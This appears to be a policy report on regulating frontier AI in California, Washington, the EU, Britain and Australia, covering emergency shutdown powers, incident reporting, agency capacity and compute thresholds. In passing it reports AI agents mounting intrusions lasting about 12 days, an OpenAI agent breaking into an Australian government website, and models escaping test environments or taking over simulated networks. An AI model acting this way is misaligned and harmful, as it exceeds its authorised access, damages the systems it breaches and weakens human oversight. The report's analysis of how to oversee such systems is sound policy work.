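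In practice, officials would first have had to hear about the attack. The agents' intrusions lasted about 12 days, so a company with 15 days to report an incident, as under SB 53, could notice a similar attack on the first day and still meet the deadline by reporting it after it ended. The November report would shorten the deadline to 48 hours for most incidents and keep a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks, Newsweek reports. A shorter deadline wouldn't help if the company hadn't noticed the attack.

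### How the government grounds aircraft

The head of the Federal Aviation Administration already has a power much like the one California's experts want. If he believes an emergency threatens air safety, he can issue an order that takes effect immediately. Airlines or manufacturers can then challenge it in a federal appeals court.

In January 2013, the FAA grounded American-operated Boeing 787s after two battery failures in nine days. One battery caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston, and the other forced an emergency landing in Japan. Nobody had died, and the cause of the failures was still unknown. The aircraft began returning to service about three months later, after Boeing redesigned the battery system.

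The FAA was slower with the 737 MAX. After the first crash in October 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the MAX within a day and European regulators followed. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded them the next day, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways.

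Officials acted against the 787 because of a battery fault that had already appeared in service. For AI, the closest equivalent is a model escaping from its test environment, which is a malfunction even if it does no damage. Three successes in ten runs show what a model can do when asked, so they are weaker grounds for an emergency order.

The 737 MAX case suggests that better measurements alone may not settle these decisions. The FAA had a numerical estimate of the danger, which no AI regulator has, and still didn't ground the aircraft until after a second crash. An estimate is much more useful if the agency has decided beforehand what level of risk would make it act.

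### Acting before the hearing

American courts let governments act first in real emergencies, though a developer could object that California would be punishing it before it had a chance to answer. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop mining that put the public in imminent danger. Mine operators could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days.

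A deadline like that would matter a great deal to a startup with one product, which might go bankrupt before an ordinary court case ended. When the FAA suspends a certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency is real, and the Board must answer within five days. California could give a judge the same five days, and have the order lapse if the state could not defend it by then.

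Going to court first can also be quick. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side if the harm would happen before it could respond. The order can last up to 14 days. Judges accept less formal evidence at this stage than at trial, so Commerce could rely on a system card and sworn statements. Commerce would still have to learn enough to write those statements, which could take longer than the hearing.

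### Mistakes in a hurry

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that undefined triggers leave officials to work out what counts as an emergency while under pressure. It makes the same criticism of the SAFE AI Act, a proposal by three members of Congress that would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

This problem is worse because real emergencies are rare. Suppose officials receive 50 alarming reports a year, and one describes a real emergency. Suppose also that they recognize a real emergency 90 percent of the time but mistake 10 percent of the harmless reports for emergencies. On average, they would order more than five unnecessary shutdowns for every necessary one. Each shutdown could interrupt the work of hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on the model.

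Those numbers are a good reason to make the first order narrow and short. For example, a 72-hour order could suspend a model's ability to act on the internet and leave its ordinary uses alone. The state could also specify in advance which events would justify an order. These might include a model running outside its approved environment when the developer can't locate every copy, or the theft of the weights of a model that had already passed a capability threshold. Officials would still have to judge whether such an event had happened, but they wouldn't have to invent the standard during the crisis.

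### Political misuse

The export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Export-control law exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review. The Trump administration had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, CNA reports, so the company had reason to fear that officials might use an emergency power to settle a political dispute.

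Anthropic's draft would apparently have required Commerce to get a judge's permission in June. This requirement is a real protection, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its models hard to stop. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

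If only Commerce can ask the judge to stop a model, an administration can also misuse that power by not asking when it favors the company. SB 1047 had a similar weakness because its enforcement depended on the Attorney General. One remedy would be to let a second body, such as a panel of outside evaluators, bring its evidence directly to the judge. The judge would still decide, so a panel that exaggerated the danger could not stop a model by itself.

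### Copies that nobody can recall

According to Al Bayan, the California report acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The state can order a developer to stop distributing a model's weights, but copies already downloaded will keep working. California could also make a local company cut off its foreign customers, but it would have little power over a foreign company running its own copy abroad.

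The last good chance to stop a downloadable model comes before its release, when the harm may still be months away and officials can't call it imminent. By the time they can, an emergency order may no longer work. A regulator therefore also needs a separate power to delay such a release on weaker evidence than an emergency order requires. SB 1047's ban might have allowed this, and the EU's existing power to restrict a model could allow it.

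A 30-day delay would give outside testers time to run several hundred more attempts on the model in the example and to see how easily they could remove its safeguards. The same result would justify less intervention if the company planned to keep the weights private, because the company could restrict the model after release if new evidence appeared.

According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed state ballot initiative would create a commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay planned expansions of AI capabilities.

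### Where the California proposal stands

As of 2 December 2026, California's shutdown power was still a proposal. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days. If he could not get it passed, he expected the next administration to do so five or six months later, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

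He has little time left. All unfinished bills lapsed when the old session ended on 30 November. The new Legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December to organize itself, then breaks until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, told KALW that action in December was unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026).

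CalMatters mentions McNerney's bill on standards and one by Senator Josh Becker on the "pacing" of AI development. Newsom's planned executive order can't create the shutdown power, because that takes legislation. Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "real shutdown authority". An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately.

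## Could an agency keep pace, and should it be state or national?

A well-funded national agency could probably keep up with frontier AI, but no government has built one with all the powers it would need. Britain has a strong team of testers but no legal right to access models, while the European Union has that right but a smaller team. Most of the big American developers are in California, but SB 53 gave the state neither a testing team nor a right of access, and Congress could override the law.

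### Staff, money and computing power

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, lists salaries between £65,000 and £145,000 for most technical recruits. Nearly half of the top salary is an allowance for technical skills. This helps the institute compete for staff, but leading developers still pay far more.

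Its American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some estimates for 2026 are $15 million because they include half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

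The center has also lost leaders and influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That might bring the center more money and attention, but it also lets politicians soften or bury a finding more easily.

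The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to a Commission answer quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together and expects about 40 more posts in 2027. That would make about 111, still well short of the 160 that a report by Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

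The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimates that the commission in the proposed ballot initiative would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. This is the best guide to the cost of a state regulator, since California has no comparable body. Companies would pay yearly assessments of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. A company with $10 billion in California revenue could owe $50 million, so assessments on a handful of developers could fund a large agency.

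Assessing six developers every four months would take roughly 63 specialists. If each cost $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the staff would cost about $19 million. If each of the 18 yearly assessments also included 300 attempts at simulated cyberattacks, using 100 million tokens per attempt at $5 per million tokens, these attempts would add $2.7 million. The total of about $22 million, which excludes investigating incidents and writing rules, is more than twice CAISI's annual funding.

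Recruitment would still be hard. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, suggested to Congress in July 2026 that testers could serve "tours of duty", or temporary government jobs, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Temporary staff would arrive already familiar with the newest models, but many would expect to return to the companies whose models they had been testing.

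### Access by law or by invitation

Developers voluntarily let AISI and CAISI see models before release, and any developer could stop. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the government to ask whether such voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The AI Office has a legal right of access instead. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release.

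However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The AI Office's right of access is therefore clearest after release, by which time AISI may have finished its tests. OpenAI could argue, for example, that the Office had no right to examine the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A new law could close this gap by giving the agency access as soon as a developer starts using a model internally.

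### Rules take longer to write than models stay ahead

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader on its index of AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Governments write rules far more slowly. A California agency proposing an ordinary regulation must allow at least 45 days for comment and has a year from the first notice to finish. A state legal office then has 30 working days to review it. If the process took a year, the lead would change about seven times at the recent pace. Federal rules can take much longer. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 major rules and found they had taken about four years on average.

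A new agency also needs time to get started. California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in November 2020. It had until July 2022 to adopt its first rules but didn't finish them until March 2023. Its rules on automated decisions and risk assessments were not final until September 2025.

Some rules still work when a new model takes the lead on the index, since it can lead by a small margin without being more dangerous. A deadline for reporting incidents, for example, would work just as well for the next model. Rules that name a specific test go out of date much faster. If an agency had proposed AISI's simulated company network as its official test in April 2026, it would have had to start again before adopting the rule, because a model completed the test in most attempts the next month.

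The agency should therefore write only the lasting parts of a test, such as the number of attempts, into regulations, and use guidance to change the test networks. If a new danger appeared, California's emergency procedure would let the agency adopt a regulation after a ten-day review, but the regulation would normally expire after 180 days unless the agency renewed it or made it permanent.

### Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

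The computing power needed to build a dangerous model falls as developers find more efficient methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Meanwhile, the biggest companies keep using more computing power for each new model.

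A regulator updating a threshold of 10^26 operations could therefore have two reasonable aims, which require opposite changes. To keep the threshold marking the same level of ability, it would have to lower it to about 1.25 × 10^25 after two years, at the eight-month halving rate. To cover only the largest training runs, it would have to raise the threshold to about 1.7 × 10^27 over the same period if those runs kept growing 4.1-fold a year. The second figure is more than 130 times the first. A legislature that tells a regulator to keep the threshold current therefore also has to say which aim it has in mind.

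Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. A developer can improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses computing power after training.

| Way of updating | Example | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature amends the law | SB 53, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | A year or more | Legislators may ignore the advice |
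| An agency changes the number | The Division's power from 2027 | About a year in California | Each change can reopen the argument over who should be covered |
| A formula changes it automatically | One-tenth of the largest known training run | Immediate | The threshold rises even as smaller models become dangerous |
| An agency designates models by their abilities | The European Commission's power over models below its threshold | As fast as the agency can test | A company may not know before training that the law will apply |

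The California ballot initiative combines two of these ideas. The law would cover a company that met fixed size criteria, such as valuation or spending, and had a system above a capability threshold set by the commission. The commission would decide every year which companies qualified. These criteria would cover an efficient model built by a rich company, but could miss the same model built by a small one.

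A low compute threshold would be easier to defend if it triggered only light duties. For example, the law could require any company training a model with more than 10^25 operations to notify the agency and run a short official test. Twenty attempts at 100 million tokens each would cost about $10,000 at the price assumed above. Only companies whose models did well on this test would face the full requirements. The agency would have to replace the test often, but a mistake in it would usually lead to an unnecessary assessment rather than a ban.

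### The case for a state and the case for a nation

The strongest argument for a state agency in California is that most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there. State officials can visit them, and state courts have jurisdiction over them. California has also acted while Congress has not. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and that California's experience could give federal policymakers evidence.

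A state regulator also protects against political changes in Washington, because several regulators are harder to silence than one. When the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its reports, no other American government body took over that work.

The national government knows more about the threats than state governments do, because its intelligence agencies collect information, much of it secret, about which countries and groups want biological weapons or are planning cyberattacks. The clearest example is nuclear weapons. Federal law restricts information about their design, so a state official without federal clearance could not write realistic questions about it or check a model's answers. A state agency would have to use federal testers or leave nuclear risks out of its tests.

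A national agency could also spare companies from conflicting rules. The present differences are manageable for a large company, which can easily meet two different reporting deadlines. It would be more serious if two states required incompatible versions of the same test. A state can reduce this risk by accepting equivalent federal rules. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services do so for incident reporting, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

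Testing and enforcement could happen at different levels of government. A national institute could test each model once and share the results with states, which could then enforce their own laws. This would work only if the institute were required to share its findings, and CAISI has recently been withholding its own.

### How opponents could challenge a state agency

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict or where Congress says so, a rule known as preemption. Congress has not preempted state laws on frontier AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation from a budget bill.

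President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Republican legislators worked with the administration on a national framework afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

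The order can't cancel a state law by itself. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the US Supreme Court said that federal law overrides state law, but the enforcement preferences of federal officials do not. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it that power. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution.

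The constitutional rule that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce looks like a fairly weak objection to ordinary state safety rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California could similarly set conditions for AI models that companies offer to Californians, as long as it treated local and outside companies alike. An order stopping a Texas company from training a model that nobody in California could use would be much harder to defend.

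Free speech challenges are a bigger danger to the disclosure rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to making companies report on whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. Those reports would have gone to the state confidentially, so keeping AI safety reports confidential would not necessarily protect the reporting requirement.

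A developer could use these cases to challenge a duty to explain why its model's catastrophic risk is acceptable. Its argument would be weaker against a duty to report a test result, such as that the model succeeded in 2 of 300 attempts, because courts give governments more room to require plain facts about a product. A state can therefore make its law easier to defend in court by asking for test records first and for opinions only where it needs them. A ban on publishing model weights would raise a separate problem, because federal courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech.

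A national agency would avoid preemption but not the limits on compelled speech. Congress would also have to say plainly that the agency may change thresholds or delay a release, because after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

### What Washington has done so far

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

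Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the accord, although a company that falsely said it was following the accord might face a claim for misleading the public. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Who monitors compliance matters because an auditor who finds a broken promise needs somewhere to report it.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures:

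- The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give CAISSI a permanent basis in law and authorize $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount.
- The Great American AI Act, drafted by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million and have the center license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override some state laws, which cost it the support of most Democrats, according to Transformer.
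- The Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would also give the center a basis in law. It would develop voluntary standards and make it easier to hire technical experts.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would require developers to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy before releasing their most advanced models. Companies that released a model without doing so would face fines of at least $1 million a day.
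- The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would let the government stop dangerous models.

The Energy Department would have some advantages as the testing agency because it runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the country's most powerful computers. Some members of the science committee have discussed moving CAISSI there, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote business.

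None of the bipartisan proposals for mandatory rules had become law by late November, according to Tam. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to start again. Even if a bill passes, an authorization such as the $20 million only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

### Australia's plan to separate testing from enforcement

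On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced a new regulator for frontier AI. In June, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that held health insurance statistics. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a public inbox, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

Under the plan, companies would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the regulator would enforce these duties with what the government calls significant penalties, and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare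 breach* reports that officials said the institute would carry out the independent assessments.

The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027. It has not yet decided which companies the law will cover, whether to use a compute threshold, what counts as a serious risk, or what "rapidly" means.

If the institute does all the testing, the regulator doesn't have to compete with it for the few people who can test a model for biological risks. The regulator would need investigators and lawyers, who are much easier to find. Unlike AISI, the Australian institute would also have legal backing for its access requests, so a company that refused an evaluation could face a penalty.

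But the plan doesn't create any more testers. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled people would come from and how anyone would know they were capable. In December 2025, the government committed A$29.9 million to set up the institute, less than a third of what its British counterpart receives in a year. Australia could save some effort by relying on British test results, if its law and its agreements with Britain and the developers let the regulator use them.

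The regulator would also need a few technical experts of its own. If the institute reported that a model had taken over 2 of 300 test networks, someone at the regulator would have to understand the result well enough to question it, choose a response and defend that choice in court. Otherwise, the institute would in effect make the decision without being legally responsible for it.

Sharing information between the two bodies is a harder problem, because developers may tell the institute less if everything they say can lead to a penalty. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended expanding "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use information that a company volunteers about an incident. The government didn't mention these protections in its November announcement, but it has separately agreed to explore similar ones.

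The American bill H.R. 9363 would provide a broad form of such protection. According to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk, for five years no federal, state or local government could use information that a company had shared with the center to regulate that company. Developers might then speak more freely, but if a company told the center that its model had escaped, a state regulator would have to prove the escape from other evidence. Australia could protect voluntary reports of near misses while letting the regulator use compulsory incident reports and the results of compulsory tests. The institute could then encourage companies to volunteer problems and still share its most important findings with the regulator, the only body able to act on them.
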